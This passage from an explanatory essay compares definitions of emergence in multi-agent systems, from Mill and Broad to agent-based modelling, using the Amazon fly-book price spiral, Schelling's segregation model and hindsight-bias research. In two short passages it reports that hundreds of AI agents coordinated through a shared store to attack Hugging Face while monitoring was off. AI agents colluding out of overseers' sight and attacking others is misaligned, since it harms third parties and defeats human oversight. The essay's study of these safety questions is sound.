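# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems: foreseeability, definitions and safety

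## Agents, composition and foreseeability

Emergent behaviour in a multi-agent system is behaviour of the whole system that arises from interactions between its members. Each ant responds only to what is near it, yet the colony forages in a coordinated way. When traders sell because a price is falling, they make it fall further, and the market can crash. Philosophers have used the word "emergent" for such behaviour since the nineteenth century. Engineers and computer scientists adopted it later, and there is still no agreed definition. Some definitions require only interaction, while others also require the outcome to be surprising, unpredictable, or derivable only by simulation. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies run AI programs in groups, sometimes by the hundred, and want to know beforehand what a group will do.

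### Agents and the systems they form

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, by some rule or towards some aim. An ant is an agent and, on a generous reading, so is a thermostat. In current AI, the word usually means a program built around a large language model, which is a system trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes such a program as a loop that sends the model a prompt asking for a next action, carries out the action in the reply, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats.

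Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines a multi-agent system as several agents of this kind working together. This definition fits Anthropic's product, in which one agent plans a search and creates others to run parts of it in parallel. It is too narrow for safety purposes, since agents can interfere with each other without working together, or even without any sign that the others exist. A broader definition is two or more agents, including rivals, that act in a shared environment and affect one another.

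Composition means putting given agents together under given rules of interaction. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write each agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does. The behaviour of the whole is then a joint policy, π₁ ⊗ π₂ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N, where ⊗ stands for whatever operation combines the parts into a system. This operation covers which agents can observe which, who moves first, how often each one acts, and what passes between them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which the same agents took their turns dramatically changed the group's results, although every agent had the same instructions about proper conduct. A description of a system therefore has to include how its agents interact as well as which agents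 it contains. Altmann and colleagues add that, from the standpoint of any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment.

Researchers describe multi-agent systems at two levels, the micro level of single agents and the macro level of the system they form. For example, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulate a social network of 1,000 agents. Each agent decides whether to share a post, knowing how many of the accounts it follows have shared it. The chance that one agent shares the post is a micro-level quantity, and the fraction of the network that the post finally reaches is a macro-level one. Social scientists and physicists call working out the second from the first the micro-to-macro problem.

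Definitions of emergence differ on whether a system's behaviour is emergent if somebody can correctly predict it from the agents and their rules of interaction. On one view, such behaviour is ordinary cause and effect, not emergence. Altmann and colleagues quote a definition of this type, on which an emergent property is neither predictable from the parts nor reducible to them, though the same paper also lists simple types of emergence that are predictable in principle. On the other view, the behaviour is still emergent. *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, a paper by Ferris for systems engineers, counts as emergent any characteristic that arises from assembling the elements and that no element shows alone, whether or not anybody expected it.

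The word often appears without a definition. For example, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) applies it to agents that had conflicting orders about which programming language to use and settled the matter by holding a performance tournament.

Readers of Newport's post about an incident in July 2026 had the same disagreement. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on separate tasks, had left messages for one another in a shared software store and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two readers disagreed much more about what to call this behaviour than about what had happened. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained the main model for multi-agent collaboration, and asked why anyone should call the collaboration emergent. The other replied that the training concerned agents delegating to sub-agents, whereas here hundreds of agents with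 distinct goals and no manager had organised themselves around a message board.

### Two booksellers and one book

A much smaller case shows the structure better because all its numbers are public. In April 2011, a researcher in the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon for another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work from 1992 that had gone out of print. Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the site listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

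Follow bordeebook's price through one round. Profnath's move produces a price of 0.9983 times the old one, and bordeebook's reply multiplies that by 1.270589. The product of the two factors is 1.268429, and every further round multiplies by the same number again, so

price after n rounds = starting price × 1.268ⁿ

The price grows by about 27% a round, doubling roughly every three rounds. The formula fits Eisen's figures almost to the dollar. The lower price on the first day implies a higher one of about $2,198,177. With the factor unrounded, the formula gives $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. After ten rounds it gives about $23.70 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

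On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much. From that level, the climb to the peak would have taken about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks at one round a day. Bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, so the climb would have begun again if profnath's had resumed too.

Neither rule runs away by itself. Hold the rival's price still at $134.97, and profnath's rule sets $134.74 and stays there. Hold the rival's price still at $106.23, and bordeebook's rule sets $134.97 and stays there. Someone could run trials of this sort for a year and never see a million-dollar book, short of typing in a rival's price of about a million dollars. Growth needs two programs that each respond to the other, with factors whose product exceeds 1:

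| Pairing | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule against a fixed price | none | settles after one step |
| Two copies of profnath's rule | 0.9966 | price halves in about 204 rounds |
| One of each | 1.2684 | price doubles in about 3 rounds |
| Two copies of bordeebook's rule | 1.6144 | price doubles in about 1.5 rounds |

Against a rival that undercuts by 0.17%, even a mark-up slightly above 0.17% takes the product of the two factors over 1, and the price still climbs without limit, though more slowly than it did with bordeebook's larger mark-up. The price each program uses as its input matters as much as the factors. If bordeebook's program had based its price on the cheapest used copy, which stayed at $35.54, it would have charged $45.16, profnath's would have settled eight cents below that, and the same two factors would have produced no loop.

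Both rules also made some commercial sense. On Eisen's reading, Profnath owned a copy and wanted to price it just below the competition. Bordeebook probably did not own one and would have to buy it elsewhere if someone ordered it, so its price had to cover that purchase. It had far more positive feedback than most sellers and could hope that a cautious buyer would pay extra for that. Eisen is guessing at the motives, but his guess explains the numbers. If he is right, each program did exactly what its owner wanted. Neither program checked whether the resulting price was reasonable.

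Someone who thinks predictable outcomes are not emergent will say that the runaway prices are just multiplication, which leaves nothing to explain. Someone on the other side will say that the runaway is a property of the pair and of neither member alone, even if a person can predict it by multiplying. They agree on every price but disagree about whether "emergent" describes the system or what somebody knew about it. If it describes what somebody knew, then it matters who that person was and what information they had.

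### What "foreseeable" can mean

An event is foreseen if someone predicts it, and foreseeable if a stated person, with stated information and effort, could have predicted it. Nothing in Eisen's account suggests that either seller foresaw the climb in prices, and both let it run for ten more rounds after the lower price had passed $1.7 million. Eisen, a biologist, did foresee the later stages. Once the pattern was clear, Eisen could predict the sellers' next prices to five significant digits, and began to think with friends about ways to exploit this.

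Anyone who knew both pricing rules could have foreseen the outcome with one multiplication. Each seller knew only its own rule, and a seller who treats the rival's price as a fact about the market would naturally expect that price to stay put. Each was missing the fact that the rival's program was also responding to the seller's own price. Eisen had access to neither program, but he inferred both rules from a public web page within days. His method needed a history of prices, which doesn't exist before the first round. A seller who wanted to know in advance would have had to ask what kinds of program might be on the other side.

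That takes effort. The sellers were large, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year, and checking every title for a rival that might respond would plausibly have cost them more than the occasional absurd listing did. Eisen also remarks that the pattern might have been harder to work out with more than two sellers. The word "foreseeable" is of little use without some limit on effort, because a person with unlimited time could foresee almost any outcome of a known mechanism.

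Foreseeability also depends on how much of the outcome a forecast has to get right. Someone who knew both pricing rules could calculate the price after n rounds, but not how many rounds there would be. The price peaked where it did because somebody finally looked at the listing on or about 19 April, which could not be predicted from either rule. Small errors also compound, so a person who put the combined factor 1% too high would be 66% too high after 51 rounds. It is far easier to foresee the *kind* of outcome, which is that two programs that price off each other can spiral, at some time and to some height. By December 2022 the mechanism had not changed since 2011, but many more people knew to expect it. That month, a reader commenting on *Book price puzzle*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, remarked that such things happen from time to time and cited the fly book as a favourite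 case, the work of two bots.

An outcome can also be foreseeable in principle but missed in practice. Each price fixes the next, so the whole climb could have been calculated from the first round, but the sellers missed it. This is an easy case, since a formula gives the price at round 50 without computing the 49 rounds before it. Many systems have no such formula, and a forecaster has to run them step by step. With agents built on language models, there is usually no written number like 1.270589, so someone has to measure how the agent responds before forecasting can start.

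A person who has all the relevant facts may not see what follows from them. Ferris poses the philosophical question of whether someone who knows certain facts thereby knows their logical consequences, and answers from experience that people who know their components well do get surprised. If knowing facts meant knowing their consequences, everyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem. Somebody at Amazon could in theory have known both multipliers, 0.9983 and 1.270589, and never thought to multiply them. An engineer can therefore be telling the truth when they say they knew how each part worked but did not foresee the result.

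Ferris distinguishes such cases, where the relationships are known and modelling can reveal their joint effect, from cases where the effect is of a kind nobody has seen before. Modelling is of little use for the second kind, because a model contains only the effects its maker thought to include. The bookseller loop is of the first kind, which is why it looks obvious afterwards.

### Two questions about safety

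For anyone deciding whether a group of agents is safe to run, the choice of word matters less than two practical questions. The first is whether evidence about single agents carries over to the system. In the booksellers' case, the evidence a tester would naturally gather did not. Both programs do well in trials against a fixed price, and those trials don't reveal the loop. A trial against a rival that changed its own price in response would have exposed it within a few rounds. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns more generally that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

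Despite this warning, Baumann and Starnini show that single-agent evidence can predict group behaviour when it is gathered in the right way. They asked one small language model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts, and number of contacts who had shared the post. From the answers they predicted how far each post would spread through the whole network, including the point at which a small initial spread becomes a cascade that reaches at least half the agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations.

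The predictions failed when they used only the *fraction* of an agent's contacts who had shared the post, as simpler models do. If an agent has 10 contacts and 2 have shared the post, the chance that it passes the post on is at most 1%. If it has 100 contacts and 20 have shared, the fraction is the same, but the chance is between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Good agreement was to be expected once the relevant quantities were measured, because these agents had no memory and decided only on what the prompt told them, whereas agents that remember and adapt are harder to predict.

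Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, fitted simple statistical models of the agents using 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 agents revised their opinions over eight rounds. Including neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but the gain for forecasts of the group depended on the test conditions. When a model forecasts a whole run, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, so early errors affect later predictions. Accurate predictions of each agent's next step are therefore weaker evidence about the group than they appear to be.

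The other question is whether anyone can find a failure before it does harm, which depends only partly on prediction. A $1,000 ceiling on the price of any out-of-print book would have stopped the climb in its ninth round, counting from the prices to which the sellers later fell back, and whoever set the ceiling would not have needed to know that the rival's program existed. So people can sometimes find a failure in time even where evidence about single agents fails to carry over.

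Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews the attack on Hugging Face and two other recent cases, and finds that all of it had been anticipated. Researchers had already published warnings about rogue swarms, and about groups of agents developing dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. OpenAI had nonetheless switched off its monitoring for the evaluations that led to the attack.

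## Definitions that require surprise or unpredictability

The idea that a predictable outcome is not emergent comes from nineteenth-century writing about chemistry. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considered when knowing the separate effects of two causes is enough to predict their joint effect. In mechanics it nearly always is. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have gone had the forces acted one after the other. Mill called this the composition of causes. Chemistry seemed to work differently. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of lead and acetic acid. Mill concluded that nobody could foresee the result of a new chemical combination without trying it, "at least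 in the present state of our knowledge".

That qualification mattered to Mill, who hoped chemists would one day find a constant relation between compounds and their elements, and use it to predict compounds they had never made. He was firmer about living things, and held that no knowledge of the substances in a tongue would ever let anyone predict that it could taste.

The word "emergent" came from George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). A resultant is a sum or difference of its causes, and anyone can trace it back to them. An emergent also arises from its causes, but nobody can follow the steps. Neither hydrochloric acid nor nitric acid alone changes gold, but a mixture of the two turns it into a chloride, and Lewes asked who could have foreseen that. Like Mill, he expected the category to shrink. Water, for example, would stop being an emergent once somebody expressed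 its formation in a formula. He also conceded that, strictly, every real effect is an emergent, because nobody knows all the factors behind it with absolute accuracy. Taken literally, this concession makes the term useless, so a workable definition needs a standard for how much knowledge is enough.

Mill describes composition both as effects that add up and as laws that keep working unaltered. The bookseller loop fits only the second description, because each program keeps applying its own multiplier, but adding together what each program does alone does not produce a runaway price. The case is clearer under Lewes's criterion. The loop is not an emergent, because the formula exists and anyone can follow it.

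### Broad's archangel

Mill's verdict on chemistry and Lewes's on water depended on what people knew at the time. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, removed that dependence. He defined a whole's characteristic behaviour as emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes, and as mechanistic if somebody could. In either case, the parts and their arrangement fully determine what the whole does. Silver and chlorine, combined in the right way, always produce something with the properties of silver chloride. If those properties are emergent, a chemist could not have derived them from any general law without examining a sample.

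Broad argues for taking this possibility seriously, starting with the example of two taps that fill a tank. Someone who has measured each tap's flow alone may expect the two together to deliver the sum, but logic does not guarantee this. If the taps share a pipe, each may deliver less while the other is running. If one runs hot and the other cold, the volume changes when the water mixes. Predicting how a whole will behave therefore always requires a law of composition as well as facts about the parts, and people overlook this law when it is familiar. We have such a law for clocks, so someone who has never seen a clock could predict exactly how one will behave from its construction and the general rules of mechanics. Broad thought we lack the law needed to make the same kind of prediction about silver chloride.

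To separate emergence from mere difficulty, Broad imagines a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. The archangel could deduce the properties of silver chloride in advance if chemistry is mechanistic, but would need a sample if chemistry is emergent. Even in a mechanistic world, the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and the changes it causes in a human nose, but not what it smells like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Broad uses an epistemological criterion, one about knowledge, for a condition he means to be metaphysical. Whether a property meets that condition doesn't depend on whether anyone is actually surprised by it.

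This is the most demanding definition in the family, and hardly anything engineers build meets it. Broad himself used artificial machines as his standard example of things that are not emergent. Deducing the booksellers' runaway prices would barely require the archangel. Testing each program a couple of times against different fixed prices would show that it applies a constant multiplier and what that multiplier is, and the product of the two multipliers shows that prices will run away. Trials in which no price runs away can therefore provide all the information needed to deduce that one will. A group of language-model agents would also fail to meet Broad's definition, at least in its outward behaviour, because an archangel who had the models' internal numbers, the text they receive and any random draws could compute every word they produce. A definition under which no group of programs is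 emergent does not help someone decide which groups need watching.

### Emergence relative to a theory

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim still defined emergence in terms of prediction, but without Broad's archangel, an imagined predictor with unlimited mathematical ability. They argued that an outcome is predictable or unpredictable only relative to the information and theories the predictor can use.

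Whether a property of a whole can be predicted from its parts depends on what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall can be found by adding the volumes of its bricks, but not by adding the volumes of its molecules. It also depends on which attributes of the parts the predictor may use. Hempel and Oppenheim credit the philosopher Kurt Grelling with observing that one property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. Anyone who knew *all* the properties of hydrogen could therefore deduce that water is transparent, so nothing is emergent if the attributes are unrestricted. Finally, the predictor needs a theory. Copper and zinc in sulphuric acid will drive a current through a wire, but predicting this requires a theory that contains laws about batteries. Even calculating a molecule's weight from the weights of its atoms requires a law that weights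 add, which relativistic physics has shown to be not strictly correct.

Their definition has a place for each of these. For an object w with a characteristic W:

A property W of an object w is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if nobody can use T to deduce that w has W from a description of w's Pt-parts in terms of the attributes in G.

Under these definitions, whether a behaviour is emergent depends on what we know at the time, so what is emergent today "may lose its emergent status tomorrow". Ferris considers this a weakness, but Hempel and Oppenheim considered it an advantage because they thought the idea of absolute unpredictability encourages scientists to give up.

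They cite Mendeleev against Broad. In 1871, Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict an unknown one, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. This refutes the claim that nobody can predict a new substance before observing it. It weakens Broad's main idea less than they suggest, because Broad accepted that chemists find general laws by comparing compounds. He denied only that chemists could derive those laws from the elements in isolation, which Mendeleev had not done.

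Under the relative definition, whether the runaway prices in the bookseller loop are emergent depends on what G contains. If G contains only the two multipliers, the runaway is emergent, because the multipliers alone do not determine whether there is a loop. If G also includes the fact that each program reads the other's price, the runaway follows by arithmetic and is not emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim give a parallel example of a set of electric batteries, whose joint voltage depends on how they are wired together. The definition also fits Baumann and Starnini's simulated social network, where how far a post spreads was emergent relative to the *fraction* of an agent's contacts who had shared it, but not once the description included their number.

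On this view, calling a behaviour emergent means specifying which information is not enough to predict it. This is more useful to a tester than a bare label, but it makes the term clumsy, because no one can use it without filling in T, Pt and G.

### Design, observation and surprise

Hempel and Oppenheim were careful to separate what nobody can deduce from what merely comes as a surprise. Half a century later, three researchers in artificial life, a field that builds simulated and robotic creatures to study lifelike behaviour, made surprise part of the criterion. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), complained that colleagues used "emergent" to attract attention and to get out of explaining their results. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, they point out, the programmer sighs and reaches for the debugger. They proposed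 a test in the spirit of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which replaces a disputed definition with a judgement by an observer. A system displays emergent behaviour if it meets three conditions:

- **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who is "fully aware of the design" describes the behaviour of the running system, over a period of time, in a language L2.
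- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

"Language" here means something like a vocabulary. L1 might contain terms for single moves and turns, and L2 terms for flocks and nests. The designer and the observer can be the same person. The observer must know the design and still be surprised by the behaviour, so the surprise of an owner who has never read the code is not evidence of emergence.

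The surprise also has to last. People are easily surprised, so Ronald and colleagues give weight to how hard the observer must work to get from L1 to L2. They compare short-lived surprise to a chat program that seems intelligent at first, but not after the tester has thought about the conversation.

Ronald and colleagues judge Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells, to be emergent. When the ant lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left; when it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction, although nothing in its two short rules describes a highway. Ronald and colleagues reject a robot that follows walls as a result of two simpler behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. The roboticist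 Luc Steels had called its wall-following emergent because no part of the robot senses or uses its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues agree that describing wall-following needs a new vocabulary, but think that an observer who knows the two simpler behaviours can readily deduce it.

Each bird in the flocking simulation steers by three rules, which keep it from crowding its neighbours, match its heading to theirs and draw it towards their average position. The resulting flock parts around obstacles and reunites. Although the simulation has not changed, Ronald and colleagues say that it was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer qualifies, because its wide use in computer graphics has removed the surprise.

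A year later, Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), divided surprise into three grades. Classical engineers aim for *unsurprise*. A civil engineer who lays out a motel from prefabricated rooms can derive the building plans from the client's wishes, and the wishes from the plans, and expects no surprises. *Unsurprising surprise* is surprise within known bounds. Engineers accept it when they use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical connection strengths set by training. The engineer cannot fully explain why such a network works, but expects it to. *Surprising surprise* leaves the observer "totally and utterly taken aback", and in engineering it is nearly always unwelcome.

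In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) write that the observer of a neural network cannot fully explain its behaviour "or predict without exact computation", which comes close to the philosopher Mark Bedau's definition of weak emergence. They illustrate the difficulty with an imagined face scanner that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer soon finds that the lighting caused the failure. That explanation is in L2, the language that describes what the device does. The engineer cannot explain the failure in terms of connection strengths, and can only retrain the network on location.

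### The test and the booksellers

For the bookseller loop, L1 consists of the two pricing rules, and L2 contains statements such as "the price of this book is rising without limit". The observer must know both rules, but at first each seller knew only one and Eisen knew neither. Eisen's astonishment at a book priced above a million dollars therefore does not satisfy the observation clause, and the test gives no result. The design clause is also a problem, because two people who had never consulted each other each designed half of the system.

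Once Eisen had worked out both rules, he was a qualified observer and was no longer surprised, because he could get from L1 to L2 with a single multiplication. The loop now fails the test for the same reason as the wall-following robot. It could pass only for someone who knew both multipliers but had not yet thought to multiply them, and only until they did.

The test therefore detects gaps in understanding but not gaps in information. This is sensible for an artificial-life laboratory, where one team writes every rule. It works much less well for systems whose agents belong to different owners, because there may be nobody who is fully aware of the design. That lack of awareness caused the sellers' trouble.

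Within its range, the test usefully marks where a designer's understanding ends. Classical methods inspire trust because engineers know the limits of the theories behind them, whereas the limits of emergent methods are unknown. Ronald and Sipper therefore wanted any product containing technology diagnosed as emergent to trigger a strict review of how the company has tested it. They also distinguish problems in producing a design from problems in the finished product. Either can occur without the other, but only the second puts the customer at risk. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, may run unpredictably and still produce a way of packing boxes that anyone can check. A program that shares out work among web servers may be well made and still fail badly when traffic reaches its limit.

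The diagnosis is a poor trigger for testing groups of agents, though, because it would flag some groups regardless of how their agents interact and miss others whose interaction causes problems. A single neural network passes the test, and language models are neural networks, so a group of language-model agents would earn the label before its members interacted. The label would not show whether the surprise came from the interaction or from the individual agents. In Ronald and Sipper's view, a product that conforms to classical practice needs only minimal testing. Each bookseller's program was classical software, a single line of arithmetic, and minimal testing would have let both through.

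### Surprise judged afterwards

Another weakness of the surprise clause is that observers usually report their surprise after they have seen the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint) describes experiments from 1975 in which people read accounts of historical and clinical cases. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and listed four possible outcomes: British victory, Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some readers got only the account, while others got an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. All the readers then gave each outcome a probability, with the four adding up to 100%.

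Readers gave an outcome a higher probability if the extra sentence had reported it. This held for likely and unlikely outcomes, and for true and false reports. The report also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to ignore the reported outcome and answer as they would have without it, but they still gave it too high a probability. In a third, people overestimated what others had known without the report. This tendency is called hindsight bias.

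Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the second experiment with 890 people. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues (2025), who preregistered one of them, concluded that the original has low replicability. A companion entry, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records that Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and again found hindsight bias, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

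In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people rated the actual outcome as 60.66% likely on average under hindsight instructions and 49.54% likely under foresight instructions. When the researchers then asked those who had begun with hindsight instructions for a foresight judgement, their average rating fell from 58.85% to 49.22%. People can apparently set an outcome aside under some conditions, contrary to Fischhoff's second experiment. The bias can also reverse. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning them, yet their memory of their own expectations shifted 7.2 points towards what had happened.

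Hindsight may have affected the judgement of Ronald and colleagues that an observer could readily deduce wall-following from the robot's two simpler behaviours, since they already knew that the robot follows walls. They might have deduced it without that knowledge, or it might only have looked easy afterwards. Overestimating how predictable a behaviour was is the more dangerous error for a designer, who may remember every past system as obvious and expect the next to be obvious too. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

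A defender of the surprise clause can reasonably reply that researchers should write down their expectations first. Ronald and colleagues note that if emergence is defined as deviation from an observer's model, a researcher would want to document her expectations before the run, and the test would become "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". The best evidence for doing this comes from research on hindsight. Bernstein (2016) recounts how Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to rate the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's coming trip to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their ratings. People who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled having thought it likely. The researchers could detect this only because they had the original answers. Some psychologists now collect forecasts of their own field's results in advance. Chandrashekar, Viganola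 and colleagues (2026) did so for attempts to repeat classic studies, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*.

Written predictions would have helped the booksellers as well. Suppose bordeebook's owner had written down that the book would stay within 10% of $134.97. One round of the loop takes the price to about $171, so the prediction would have failed within a day or so, when the book was still cheap. But a written prediction covers only what its author thinks to mention, and a designer doesn't have a list of possible outcomes like the four Fischhoff gave his readers. If nobody writes about each price being set from the other, the record will show that nobody foresaw the runaway price, but not whether anyone could have.

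Repeated predictions can also provide a measure of how long surprise lasts, which is otherwise vague. After the first surprising run, an observer who knows the design predicts each later run under changed conditions. Eisen could forecast the prices as soon as he had found the pattern, so his surprise was over. The engineer with the face scanner might learn to predict that it will fail in new lighting, but still be unable to tell from the connection strengths which other changes would make it fail.

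## Definitions that require only interaction

Many definitions of emergence compare a whole with its parts, regardless of whether the result surprises an observer. The least demanding is nominal emergence. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau counts a property of a whole as nominally emergent if it is a kind of property that the parts cannot have. The fluidity and transparency of a cup of water qualify, because a single water molecule can be neither fluid nor transparent. The water's mass does not qualify, because molecules have mass too.

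Nominal emergence does not require the parts to interact. A circle consists of points, and a point has no shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent although the points do not interact. Anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can derive that the figure is a circle. Bedau therefore also classes being a circle as a resultant, a property that follows simply from the parts. On this definition, a property can be both emergent and entirely predictable.

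The booksellers' runaway price is nominally emergent if described as a loop in which each price determines the other, which takes two sellers, but not if described only as a price that rises by 27% a round, since a single program could raise its own price by 27% a day. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* uses a slightly looser wording, in which a property of a system is emergent if no fundamental element has it. The runaway price is emergent in this sense under either description, because neither bookseller's program raises prices without limit by itself.

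### Patterns from local interaction

Social scientists who simulate populations on a computer usually include interaction in their definition of emergence. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell defined emergent phenomena as "stable macroscopic patterns arising from local interaction of agents". The booksellers' loop fits this definition well enough, since each program reads one rival's price and the price grows by a stable factor.

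Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, an essay first published in 1999, explains what is wrong with the alternatives. Some researchers equate "emergent" with "surprising", and he and Axtell had already asked, "Surprising to whom?" The essay adds an argument from logic against Broad's definition. Every run of a computer program corresponds to a logical deduction from the program and its input. This holds even for programs that use random numbers, because computers produce those by deterministic formulas. So:

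- If a simulation generates a pattern, the pattern is deducible.
- If a pattern is emergent in Broad's sense, it is not deducible.
- Therefore no pattern that a simulation generates is emergent in Broad's sense.

Researchers who grow flocks or markets on a computer and call them emergent must mean something other than what Broad meant. This argument is weaker against definitions based on surprise, since a deduction can exist without anyone having worked through it. Epstein's better point against those definitions is that we can explain something without being able to predict it. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will happen, and electrostatics explains lightning without predicting where it will strike. Likewise, if a group of agents does something nobody could have predicted, the behaviour may still be explainable.

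Epstein also considers the old claim that no description of an individual bee can explain the hive. He replies that an adequate description of a bee includes how it responds to other bees, and that a modeller who gets those rules right will also reproduce the hive. Hempel and Oppenheim limited which attributes of the parts count, whereas Epstein concludes that a description without the rules of interaction is inadequate. An adequate description of Bordeebook would therefore say that it charges 1.270589 times profnath's latest price, which is one of the two rules in the loop, and not just that it charges $134.97.

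By the end of the essay, Epstein doubts that the word is worth keeping. He writes that if it means only that something arises from local interaction, "a special term hardly seems necessary", and he includes himself among those who have used it too loosely.

### Schelling's model

Epstein gives Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation as a pioneering example of this kind. Schelling ran his early experiments without a computer, and a small version can be worked through on paper. Twelve households sit around a ring, with types A and B alternating. Each household looks only at its two next-door neighbours and is content if at least one of them is of its own type, so it tolerates a neighbourhood that is half unlike itself. The households take turns in order around the ring. On its turn, a discontented household moves forward to the nearest place between two others where it would be content,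 and the gap it leaves closes up.

| | The ring | Average share of like neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | 0% |
| After four moves | A A A B B B A A A B B B | 67% |

Each of the four moves takes a household past one neighbour, and after the fourth everyone is content. A random arrangement of six As and six Bs would give an average of 45% like neighbours. No household wanted more than 50%, and the arrangement AABBAABBAABB would have given each of them exactly that. They ended up with more because a household that moves to suit itself also changes the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it joins.

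The result depends sharply on the threshold. If households need no like neighbours, nobody moves and the ring stays perfectly mixed. If they need two, they never stop moving, because a ring with both types always has borders, and a household on a border has an unlike neighbour.

Anyone who has worked through an example like this expects mild preferences to produce clusters the next time, even if they can't predict the exact map in a larger model. Teachers still call this foreseeable clustering emergent. The University of Twente's *Emergence*, a teaching page on simulation, describes a model in which households move away from unlike neighbours, and lists the resulting segregation patterns as what emerges.

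### What emerges and what the modeller imposes

The Twente page explains one heading of the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard format for describing agent-based models. In these simulations, the modeller writes rules for individual agents and then watches what the population does. University of Leeds' *Design Concepts (General)* words the question under this heading as "What emerges from the model (rather than being imposed)?" A result is emergent if it comes from the agents' decisions and behaviour, and imposed if a rule fixes it more or less directly.

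In this definition, emergent results are often unpredictable, but a modeller does not have to show that they are. According to the Twente page, modellers should expect emergent results "to vary in complex and perhaps unpredictable ways" when the agents or their environment change, while imposed results are "relatively predictable and independent of agent behavior". The word "perhaps" means that a result can vary quite predictably with the agents' behaviour and still count as emergent.

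The distinction is also a matter of degree, and the same pattern may be imposed in one model and emergent in another. In one of the page's examples, modellers used nine known patterns to design and test a model of birds that eat insect pests on coffee farms. Five of the patterns emerge mainly from the birds' foraging and habitat. The other four are at least partly imposed, mostly because they follow directly from rules about the pest's life cycle. The modellers could have made those four emerge too by simulating the underlying mechanisms, but decided the extra complexity was unnecessary.

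The climb in the booksellers' prices counts as emergent because it depends on both programs' multipliers. If Amazon had enforced a ceiling of $1,000, the highest price would have been imposed rather than emergent, because any two programs whose multipliers have a product above 1 would reach the same ceiling. The number of days they took to reach it would still have been emergent.

### More than an aggregate

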